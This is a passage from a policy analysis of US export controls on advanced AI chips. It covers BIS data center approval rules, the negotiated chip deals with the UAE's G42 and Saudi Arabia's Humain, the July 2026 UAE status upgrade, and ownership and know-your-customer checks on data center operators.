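BIS recognized that it needed cooperation from governments, but its rules were inconsistent about which ones. For national approval, the guidelines required an arrangement with the country where the company was based, while Part 748 referred to assurances from the country where it wished to operate. If a Malaysian company wanted to build in Kenya, the guidelines required an arrangement with Malaysia, although only Kenya could admit inspectors or refrain from seizing the chips.

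Universal approval had a bigger gap, because an American company could have placed 7 percent of its computing power in a country whose government had promised nothing. BIS kept the right to set extra conditions for entering particular countries, and it presumably trusted the company to choose its locations sensibly. But an American owner has no more power than a local one to get inspectors into the country.

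### Too costly, or not strict enough

The industry's best-known complaint about the Framework was about sales lost to Chinese suppliers. Companies also dislike the cost of proving compliance. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter hostile to the Framework, describes investors as resigned to ever more spending on rules "written by people who have never built a data center."

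The official figures are a poor guide to the burden of compliance. For the 2024 program, BIS relied on an existing paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, an average across all kinds of filings. Describing a data center's network, customers and security plans would take much longer. The estimate also left out the cost of the security measures themselves.

Still, the largest sites could probably afford the security measures. At around $25,000 each, the 40,000 H100s of the first national allowance would cost $1 billion, so every $10 million spent on security would add 1 percent to that cost. The burden was heavier for an operator that wanted only 5,000 chips or whose existing building had windows. Most local operators would also have started from nothing, while the big American cloud companies already met FedRAMP High for their government customers.

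Delay is a stronger objection. A universal applicant had a 30-day target, and the 180-day notice it gave for a new site could run during construction, though not if it planned to rent finished space. A national applicant had no target and had to wait for two governments to reach an arrangement. Once approved, it would no longer need a license for each shipment, which over several years could have saved more time than the application took. But BIS could revoke the approval and end that saving. In September 2025, it withdrew the older type of approval from chip factories in China, including one of SK hynix's, with about four months' notice (BIS 2025).

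The standards were also arguably too weak. FedRAMP High is a standard for unclassified data, but BIS was concerned about attacks by foreign intelligence services. The deadline was also generous, since a national operator approved early could have installed 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, before it had to meet the main security standards in January 2026. BIS had reduced this risk by keeping the most valuable weights out of locally run sites, but the chips and any data customers stored on them would have had less protection.

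Stricter standards could have backfired, however. A company that failed to win approval could still apply for ordinary licenses under the national cap, and small buyers needed no license. Neither route automatically required buyers to follow the 19 guidelines. If BIS had set standards that few local operators could meet, more chips might have ended up in sites with weaker security. Earlier deadlines and firmer promises from hosts would have been easier to justify, since neither would have made the buildings much more expensive.

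### Use, and what is left

BIS does not appear to have announced the approval of any data center under either version. An approval could have gone unannounced, because a company could start receiving chips once it had an approval letter, before BIS updated its public list. The government prepared for shipments by creating customs filing codes for both universal and national approvals, which it described in a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. But the October 2024 program ran for only about three months before BIS rewrote it, and the new version had four months before BIS said it would not enforce the Framework. No processing time is on record, so the 30-day target remains untested.

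The 19 guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, after the policy had ended, and they included security deadlines that had passed seven months earlier. Gayed reports that the November 2026 repeal removed the whole data center program from the regulations. That would include the October 2024 version, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions only the Framework.

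BIS can still make any of the 19 guidelines a condition of an individual license. But it keeps license applications confidential, so a host government can no longer read in advance what its companies will have to promise, or find out what BIS asked of its neighbors.

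## Negotiating between governments: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

While BIS wrote, shelved and repealed its general rules, the UAE and Saudi Arabia got chips through negotiation. Both offered security promises, money and diplomatic support. The UAE started about two years earlier and was much further along by late 2026. Neither government has published its main agreement with Washington in full, so outsiders must reconstruct the terms from press releases, company statements and one regulation.

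### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The first promises came from a company, G42. According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), it reached an understanding with BIS in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures. The public learned of the understanding only through press reports.

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement." Microsoft (2024) described it as an agreement between G42 and Microsoft, made in consultation with both governments, and in November 2025 Microsoft called it a binding framework "between two private companies." Despite its name, it is therefore a contract, not a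 treaty or a political arrangement between states.

The companies have not published the contract. According to Microsoft's summary, both must at least match US standards for securing buildings and networks, controlling exports and transfers of technology, protecting data, using AI responsibly and checking customers. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024), a Reuters story in Atoll Times, describes a rule that G42 must determine who is using Microsoft's technology. Fast Company Middle East, citing the New York Times, reported that G42 also agreed to remove Huawei and other Chinese equipment from its operations. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) suggests that this commitment pleased the Biden administration most.

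The arrangement helped Washington by giving an American company, Microsoft, a seat on G42's board. Microsoft had a strong interest in keeping its own export licenses, so it would have had a lot to lose if G42 had let a Chinese military customer use its machines. But Microsoft also owned part of G42 and earned money from it, which gave it reasons to overlook small breaches. If it had overlooked them, the US government probably could not have sued, because it was not a party to the contract. It could only have refused the next license, which it could have done without the contract.

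Congress had no vote on the agreement but had some influence. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that the partnership might eventually involve transferring sophisticated chips and tools, and a senior Republican congressman warned that this could have national security implications. Microsoft says it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement, and changed the text in response to their suggestions.

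The Biden administration then licensed Microsoft to bring chips into the UAE. By late 2025 Microsoft had used those licenses to install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s. The A100, a 2020 chip, has a little under a third of the H100's computing power, so this was equivalent to about 6,800 H100s, a modest amount for a country that wanted to be a center of AI.

### May 2025: a campus and two investment pledges

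President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week that the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework. In Riyadh he announced that Saudi Arabia would invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit. In Abu Dhabi the American and Emirati governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and plans for a data center campus that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, starting with 1 gigawatt.

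The official text of the partnership, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long. It mentions "a set of joint commitments" for protecting technology but does not list them, and it requires the campus to meet "robust US security standards" without naming them. The United States promised to facilitate the campus and make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. The two governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

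The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus that G42 would build and operate in partnership with American companies. The two governments would work together to improve customer checks, and the computing power would be reserved for large US cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers." A White House statement, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, said the UAE had committed to align its national security regulations further with those of the United States and to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

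The matching promise is the most concrete of these because a data center's capacity can be measured. Matching the whole campus would cost about $250 billion, based on a common industry estimate of around $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. But the published wording doesn't specify how to count partial investments. If an Emirati fund buys a tenth of a 1-gigawatt site in Texas, it could claim to have financed either 1 gigawatt or 100 megawatts. There is also no public deadline.

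The UAE's promise to align its security regulations with those of the United States would, if kept, benefit Washington more than the UAE's other commitments, because only this one would bind every company in the country. It is also the vaguest commitment, and nobody outside the two governments can say which Emirati laws have to change, or how.

Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025, but no official statement gave a number. The licenses that followed covered far fewer chips.

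### November 2025: equal licenses

Microsoft again went first in September 2025, when the Commerce Department licensed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s (about 19,000 H100s) to the UAE under what Microsoft called "updated and stringent technology safeguards." The Associated Press noted in *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (Fortune, 2025) that Trump had said such chips would not leave the United States.

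Saudi Arabia reached its own agreement on November 18, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House. American officials called it an AI Memorandum of Understanding. The joint statement in Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* refers to a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed. These are probably two names for the same document, but that is hard to confirm without the text.

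The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit devotes one sentence to the memorandum, saying it would give the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence." When a reporter asked for more, the White House said it had no further details (Kelley, in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*). The State Department's description, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, new infrastructure and "high-value investments." Neither description assigns a security duty to anyone in particular.

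The UAE and Saudi Arabia started from different positions on duties about Chinese suppliers. The UAE's G42 had Chinese investments to sell and Huawei equipment to remove, so outsiders could check whether it had done so. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, had little to remove, so its undertaking concerns future purchases. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, reportedly promised to keep Huawei equipment out, but the official descriptions of the memorandum do not mention Huawei or any other supplier. A promise by Humain also would not cover the rest of Saudi Arabia, where Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023.

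The AI memorandum was also a small part of a large package. During the same visit, Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion and signed a defense agreement and a critical minerals framework. The United States approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters, the Saudis agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks, and the two governments declared that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear energy.

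The next day the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements," which suggests BIS was still working out the details. People familiar with the approvals declined to describe the conditions to Bloomberg (Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the deals and argues for more American computing power in the Gulf, but it also argues for publicizing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports.

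Each of these licenses covered the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, measured by speed on 16-bit numbers, where one GB300 matches a little over two H100s. Measured by TPP, the figure could be as high as 130,000, because Nvidia designed the GB300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Both figures are well above the Framework's national cap of 50,000 and near the 100,000 it would have allowed one approved local operator by the end of 2025. Although the administration had called the Framework counterproductive, the amounts it licensed to these two buyers were not far from the Framework's limits.

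The licenses were small compared with what the buyers wanted. Humain said on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allowance. For the Abu Dhabi campus, Humain's later plans offer a rough guide to how many chips a gigawatt holds. Humain expects about 27,000 chips to need 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts each:

35,000 chips × 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 110 megawatts

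That is about a ninth of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 (2025) is building for OpenAI, and 2 percent of the full campus. American companies could get their own licenses to fill some of the space. Still, the Commerce Department had released only a first installment and could see how G42 and Humain behaved before releasing the next. This seems like the right way to sell the chips, since the supplier's leverage lies in those it has not yet delivered.

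### The July 2026 rule

The installments did not last long for the UAE. At a working group meeting between the two governments on March 26, 2026, American officials repeated their commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance," according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). They also acknowledged G42's progress on its Regulated Technology Environment, which was already operating. G42 had offered to build a system that would let American officials see who was using its chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called this offer "a voluntary framework" in remarks published in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

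The first chips under the partnership had arrived by May, but by then the campus needed many more. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, had spoken of 200 megawatts in 2026, and the UAE Embassy later raised this to 500. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 500 megawatts is enough for about 160,000 chips, more than four times the number G42's license allows.

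On July 10 BIS changed the UAE's treatment in three ways.

First, BIS took the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, the lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. This had practical effects outside AI. Under the old status, according to the Federal Register notice, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati defense fair. BIS also lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's own drone programs.

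BIS then added the UAE to group A:5, alongside close American allies. Membership normally makes a country eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception that covers many military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. BIS limited STA for the UAE to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

Finally, BIS used the same list for AI chips. It kept the license requirement for the UAE and exempted only the listed recipients:

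| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Eligible | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Eligible | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | Not eligible | April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | License, with favorable review | Not eligible | Not applicable |
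| All others | License | Not eligible | Not applicable |

The exception applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. State-owned companies and government contractors do not count as government agencies. This matters in a country where the state does much of its business through companies it owns. BIS tied the end date for G42 and Core42 to their becoming US companies.

BIS's upgrade of the UAE's export control status greatly eased controls on AI chips for G42, but not for unlisted Emirati companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that it was not a general easing for these chips. G42's November 2025 license specified a number of chips and a set of conditions. Supplement No. 8 sets no limit on how many chips G42 may buy and no security standard for the buildings that house them. General bans on certain users and uses still apply,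 and the chips G42 bought under the old license presumably still carry its conditions. But a license condition normally covers only what an exporter ships under that license, so it is doubtful that those conditions apply to the chips G42 has bought since. BIS may have preserved them through a private understanding. If it has not, it can hold G42 to its promises mainly by threatening to let the approval lapse.

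Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which could block an approval under the validated end user program, has no vote or required role here, even though listed companies can also gain access to military goods. BIS said it would look at each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record," but it published no guidance for applicants comparable to the 19 guidelines.

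The UAE may also have benefited as an investor. Foreign buyers of some American technology companies must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens such purchases for security risks, but eligibility for STA can remove that duty. Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, expect companies that join the list to have fewer mandatory filings. Morgan Lewis interprets the benefit as limited for now to the Emirati government, because G42 and Core42 cannot use STA. Under either interpretation, the change partly fulfills the American promise of May 2025 to make Emirati investment easier.

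The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave more than one reason for easing export controls on the UAE. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), its announcement, first cites military cooperation, including the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024 and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It then cites the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology and its reaffirmed promise to match its data centers with investments in the United States. The Federal Register notice gives more space to security and calls the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade.

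BIS estimated that the rule would spare exporters about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

### Saudi Arabia in late 2026

Saudi Arabia has had no comparable upgrade. It is still in group D:4, so Humain needs a license for its chips. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the US offers similar treatment to other Gulf countries. Under that template, Humain would not qualify as a government agency because it is a state-owned company, so BIS would have to list it by name.

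In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced an 84-megawatt AI computing plan, with a first phase before the end of the year and larger deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, 2026, in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. On a simple count, the plan's 27,000 chips fit within the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorized. If Humain buys newer, faster chips than the GB300, it will use up its allowance sooner.

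Humain's other announced projects are much larger. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a 500-megawatt project with Elon Musk's xAI, a site with AMD and Cisco that is meant to grow from 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, and a 2-gigawatt cluster with the startup Luma AI. Together they total 3.5 gigawatts, about 40 times the October plan. At the same ratio of chips to power, they would need over a million chips, but the Commerce Department has announced permission for only 35,000. AMD's chips need licenses, as Nvidia's do.

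Money is less of a problem for Humain. The state oil company Aramco paid $2.6 billion for 49 percent of it in a deal that closed around the start of November 2026 (Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026)). Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports another $667 million for infrastructure. Aramco's purchase moved about half of Humain from one arm of the Saudi state to another, while G42 was preparing to bring in American owners.

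### The terms side by side

| Commitment | UAE | Saudi Arabia | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut Chinese ties | G42's 2023 understanding with BIS and 2024 contract with Microsoft | Humain's reported pledge on Huawei | Press reports |
| Protect US technology from diversion or foreign influence | May 2025 partnership | November 2025 memorandum | A few sentences |
| Check customers | Microsoft contract; joint work with Washington | None known | The subject, without the rules |
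| Reserve computing power for US and approved cloud companies | May 2025 partnership | None known | One sentence |
| Align national security regulations with the US | May 2025 partnership | None known | One sentence |
| Meet security and reporting conditions | G42's November 2025 license | Humain's November 2025 license | That the conditions exist |
| Invest in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion | Totals |
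| Match domestic data centers with US ones | May 2025 partnership, reaffirmed July 2026 | None known | One sentence |
| Supply chips (US) | 35,000 GB300s for G42, then no limit until April 2027 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Quantities |
| Raise the country's export status (US) | Group A:5 | None | Full text |

The US concessions to the UAE are in the Code of Federal Regulations, where any exporter can rely on them, but the UAE's promises appear mostly in press statements by American officials. Emirati officials may have signed something much more precise, but another country seeking a similar deal could not find out what it would have to offer.

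### What Washington was paid for

Officials in both administrations have presented security as a condition of access to the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that the UAE agreement had "strong security guarantees" against diversion and that American companies would operate the data centers. Critics suspect that the United States sold the chips in exchange for investment or help against Iran, or because of private business ties.

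Diplomacy seems to have determined how many chips G42 and Humain got in November 2025, though the two deals are only a partial test. By then G42 had been working on its security record for over two years. It had sold its Chinese holdings, replaced its Huawei equipment, accepted a Microsoft executive on its board and signed a binding contract on security standards. Humain was six months old. If the Commerce Department had set quantities according to proven security, G42 should have received more. Instead, both companies got 35,000 chips on the same day, within 24 hours of the Saudi crown prince's visit to the White House.

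Humain may have had to accept stricter conditions to make up for its short record, even though the quantities were the same. If so, the department could show it by publishing an outline of the conditions. Guard rosters and network diagrams should stay secret, but the 19 guidelines were public, so BIS did not think in January 2025 that the standards themselves needed to be secret.

By July 2026 the UAE had its upgrade and Saudi Arabia did not, although the Saudis had also pledged an enormous investment and signed a defense agreement, so a large pledge was not enough by itself. The UAE also had a longer security record, a specific promise to match its data centers, and a part in the war with Iran. The timing favors the war as the explanation. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Emirati officials had lobbied for chip access for years, approached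 the White House directly after the operation against Iran began, and pointed to the trade benefits India had gained after becoming a major defense partner. But G42's controlled environment had also started operating by the spring, and a cautious official could have been waiting for that.

The rule's content is better evidence of the administration's motives than its timing. BIS could have let A:5 status take its normal effect, which would have freed chips for everyone in the UAE. Instead it named the buyers, denied G42 the wider exception for military and other sensitive goods, and gave it nine months. These security measures suggest that the administration wanted more than to reward an ally. But it also removed the limit on G42's purchases without publishing any standard for the company's buildings, which it probably would not have done if data center security had been its main concern.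 Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been "a great partner with Iran," meaning in the war, but that this did not show it could keep a data center secure.

Washington seems to have made security a condition for entering negotiations, and to have been less willing to compromise on it than on any other condition while G42 still had Chinese partners. Once G42 had met that condition, the number of chips and the date of their release depended more on what else the UAE could offer. This interpretation fits Saudi Arabia less well, because there is no public evidence that Humain had to do anything comparable before receiving its first license.

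The investment pledges are so large that they deserve some skepticism as payment for chips. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, or $140 billion a year, which is about a quarter of its annual output. Its sovereign funds could cover some of that by moving existing assets, and it is hard to know how much of the money would have gone to American companies anyway. The UAE Embassy reported in June 2026 that Lutnick and the Emirati official Khaldoon Al Mubarak had reviewed a report showing the UAE well ahead of its first-year targets. If so, the UAE still had much of its leverage over Washington, because nine years of the pledge remained.

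The charge about private interests concerns Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, who controls G42. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the July rule "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme," referring to financial ties between Tahnoon and Trump. The best documented tie dates from May 2025, when MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

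The Trump family's company has licensed its name to projects in Saudi Arabia too, so comparing the two countries does not help much in judging the charge. Each decision also has an adequate public explanation, so proving the charge would require evidence of how officials made the decisions. But secrecy over the terms makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. The company's ownership would matter less if G42's security conditions were public and demanding.

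Tahnoon's position also creates a conflict of interest within the Emirati government, which has promised to stop chip diversion and regulate G42. He is the official responsible for national security, and he controls G42. If American officials found a problem at one of G42's data centers, they would have to ask him to act against his own company.

The administration's defenders base their case on competition with China. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the partnerships tie the Gulf's digital infrastructure to American technology instead of Chinese alternatives and open new markets for American companies. The Middle East Institute goes further, arguing that leadership in AI depends on total computing power and that the United States should increase its own by building with partners abroad. On this view, price matters somewhat less, since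 Washington would want the data centers in the Gulf even without payment.

That argument is persuasive for data centers that American companies run for American customers. It is weaker for chips that G42 owns and rents out, because those chips add to American computing power only as long as the UAE stays aligned with the United States. The American Security Project, another Washington think tank, takes a middle position in *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*. It accepts that refusing to export could leave the region to Beijing, but asks for more safeguards against the transfer of technology and data to China.

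Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls on chip exports. In November 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass a group of chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for export controls in the annual defense policy bill. An analyst told Hancock that Congress has little direct power over the Gulf deals because the executive branch issues the licenses. But Congress wrote the statute under which BIS issues them, and could amend it to require BIS to publish the security conditions for large sales or to notify Congress before adding a company to Supplement No. 8.

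## Checking who owns a data center and who uses it

Under US rules, BIS checks where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Since November 2023, it has applied this test to companies that want to buy advanced chips, and since November 2026 to companies that want to rent a large number of them. BIS cannot directly see a foreign operator's shareholder agreements or customer list, so it relies on exporters and operators to find the answers, which often requires records that only a government can access.

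### The headquarters test

Suppose a hypothetical company, Johor Compute, runs a data center in Malaysia. Lion Holdings, in Singapore, owns all of Johor Compute, and Pearl Technology, headquartered in Shenzhen, owns all of Lion. When Johor Compute orders chips, the exporter first checks Johor Compute's own headquarters, which is in Malaysia and raises no problem under this test. The exporter then follows the ownership up to Pearl, the ultimate parent. Because Pearl is headquartered in Shenzhen, the sale needs a license.

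Lion could move to Dublin without changing the result. The place of incorporation makes no difference either. Many Chinese technology companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands and have their headquarters in Beijing or Shenzhen.

BIS's example in the regulation is a Chinese cloud provider operating outside the countries to which exports already needed licenses. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement covers every destination outside the United States, so Pearl could not avoid it by building in Germany. The guidance spares the existing chips of genuine operators, so Johor Compute could keep its old servers running, but it would need a license to buy new ones. The guidance defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent."

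The test is easy to apply, since a salesperson usually needs only an annual report and a company register. But it also covers some unlikely companies, such as Volvo Cars, which has its headquarters in Gothenburg but is majority-owned by Geely, a carmaker based in Hangzhou. As the guidance is worded, Volvo needs a license or an exception to put advanced chips in a Swedish data center.

A more serious problem is that the test can miss a company that is mostly Chinese-owned. Suppose Pearl cuts its stake in Lion to 30 percent, two other Chinese companies buy 30 percent each, and a Singaporean founder holds the rest. Chinese companies now own 90 percent of Lion, but none of them has a majority, so Lion arguably has no parent. Lion is then at the top of its own ownership chain, with headquarters in Singapore.

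In September 2025, BIS wrote a more exact ownership rule for a different purpose, extending the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they together own at least half. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule two months later, during a trade truce with Beijing. The rule covered named companies rather than every company from a given country, but BIS could count ownership the same way for the headquarters test, and Lion would then fail it.

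Debt is harder to deal with. A Chinese bank could lend Lion the price of the chips and take them as collateral without owning any shares. If Lion defaulted and the bank took over, the headquarters test would then show Chinese ownership, but the chips would already be in the data center. The 2025 guidelines for approved data centers required companies to report such debts to BIS, but the headquarters test does not.

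Pearl could also sell its shares and keep a contract to manage the site. Its engineers would still hold the administrator passwords, which matter more than shares to anyone who wants to use the machines. BIS could argue that Pearl was a user of the chips, so the sale needed a license. But the exporter would have to know about the contract, which does not appear in a company register.

State influence is the hardest to measure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Manus, a maker of AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. If a company moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, the result of a test based on headquarters location changes that day, even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing. Some companies move for ordinary commercial reasons, but the test can't distinguish those moves from cosmetic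 ones.

The approval guidelines banned military and intelligence ties, so they covered relationships as well as locations. In the version that CustomsMobile reproduces, the ban extended to staff in their professional roles. Checking staff ties takes far more investigation than finding a headquarters. It would be excessive for an order of fifty chips but seems worthwhile for an order of fifty thousand, as does asking to see the loans and management contracts.

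BIS has moved a little in this direction with the November 2026 rule, which requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The duty to investigate therefore seems wider than the license requirement. An exporter has to find Pearl's 30 percent stake, though the stake alone may not mean the sale needs a license.

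### Turning G42 into an American company

In the UAE, the US government has asked the main local operator to become American, in addition to keeping Chinese owners out. According to the Federal Register notice of July 2026, G42 and Core42 must apply to BIS to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Neither the notice nor the regulation defines a US company.

On the loosest reading, an American company is one organized under American law, which is how the export regulations define a corporate "U.S. person." G42 could meet that condition within days by placing itself under a Delaware holding company. Its Emirati owners and managers would stay in place, and the US government would gain little beyond an American entity to take to court.

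BIS may instead have meant headquarters, since that is its usual test. The same rule describes Amazon, Microsoft and the other American companies on the approved list as "U.S.-headquartered." If so, its choice of a different phrase for G42 is odd. Moving G42's headquarters would bring senior managers and company records to the United States, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control the company from Abu Dhabi.

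The most demanding reading would require majority American ownership, and the only step toward that on public record is vague. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from July that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own minority stakes, so another minority sale would change little. G42 does not appear to have announced that it will sell control or move its headquarters.

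The deadline is also less strict than it seems, because if G42 is still Emirati in April, it can apply for approval like any other company in the UAE. A decision can take 30 days, so G42 would need to apply by about March 7 to be sure of an answer in time. In effect, BIS has set a date for reviewing G42 and told the company which result it would prefer.

*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports the view of Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's Core42, that the new status is good for security. He also called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. Al Kaissi has an interest in the matter, but American directors would at least have more to fear from an American prosecutor than Emirati directors do. Since November, G42 would have another reason to move to the United States, because the new rule's exclusion for American-headquartered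 companies could help it expand into Malaysia or Singapore. The wording doesn't seem to require that a company's owners be American too.

How much the UAE would give up depends on which interpretation BIS adopts. If a Delaware holding company were enough, the UAE would give up almost nothing. If control had to move to the United States, people there would decide where G42 built next and which customers got priority when chips were short, and they might well choose to build in Texas instead of the UAE. The company could also owe US tax on profits it made in the Gulf.

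The UAE's data would also be more exposed to American courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. Core42 runs cloud services for the Abu Dhabi government. If Core42 became an American company, a warrant addressed to it could cover Emirati official records. The UAE has already accepted some of this risk, because those services run on Microsoft's cloud.

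The UAE would still control the site's land, its electricity supply and the police, and could still seize the chips. An American G42 would therefore protect Washington against a disloyal company much better than against a disloyal government. If Tahnoon gave up control, though, the official responsible for the UAE's national security would no longer be policing his own company.

Few other host states would accept majority American ownership. France certifies cloud services for sensitive government data only if owners from outside the EU hold no more than 24 percent each and 39 percent together, to keep foreign governments from reaching the data. A French operator that sold a majority to Americans would lose the certificate. Countries that build a national operator to depend less on American companies would defeat that purpose by making such a sale. Washington could get much of what it wants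 from a smaller concession, such as an American shareholder with a veto over new customers and security staff.

### What a know-your-customer check consists of

Even if a data center's owners pass review, its operator may rent the chips to customers who should not have access to them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, renting through the cloud is now "a path of least resistance" for buyers that cannot get the chips shipped to them. Know-your-customer checks, similar to those banks have run for decades, are meant to stop such buyers from renting the chips.

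The operator first checks a new customer's identity. It asks for registration papers, an address and the names of the people who can sign for the company, and compares them with official registers and sanctions lists. It also checks that the payments come from an account in the customer's own name. These checks catch careless impostors, but a shell company with genuine papers passes them.

When banks check who owns a company, they look for the people behind it, which in the United States usually means anyone who owns 25 percent or more. A data center operator applying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) test looks instead for the company's ultimate parent and where that parent is headquartered. In its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures and a list of remote users by location and ultimate parent. To catch a case like Lion's, an operator would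 also have to identify the people who own the company.

The last stage is checking how the customer uses the chips. The customer says what it will run, and the operator compares this with what it can observe without reading the customer's data, such as the number of chips in use, the hours and the network traffic. A large training run tends to keep hundreds of chips working in sync for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily routines. A customer that said it was rendering films but whose usage resembled a training run would need to explain the discrepancy.

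The operator has to repeat these checks, because companies change hands and a customer can start small and grow. Resellers make checking harder, because the operator's customer may be an honest Singaporean cloud company whose own largest customer is in Beijing. The operator then has to make the reseller run the same checks and show the results. American investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, was serving Chinese users in a similar way.

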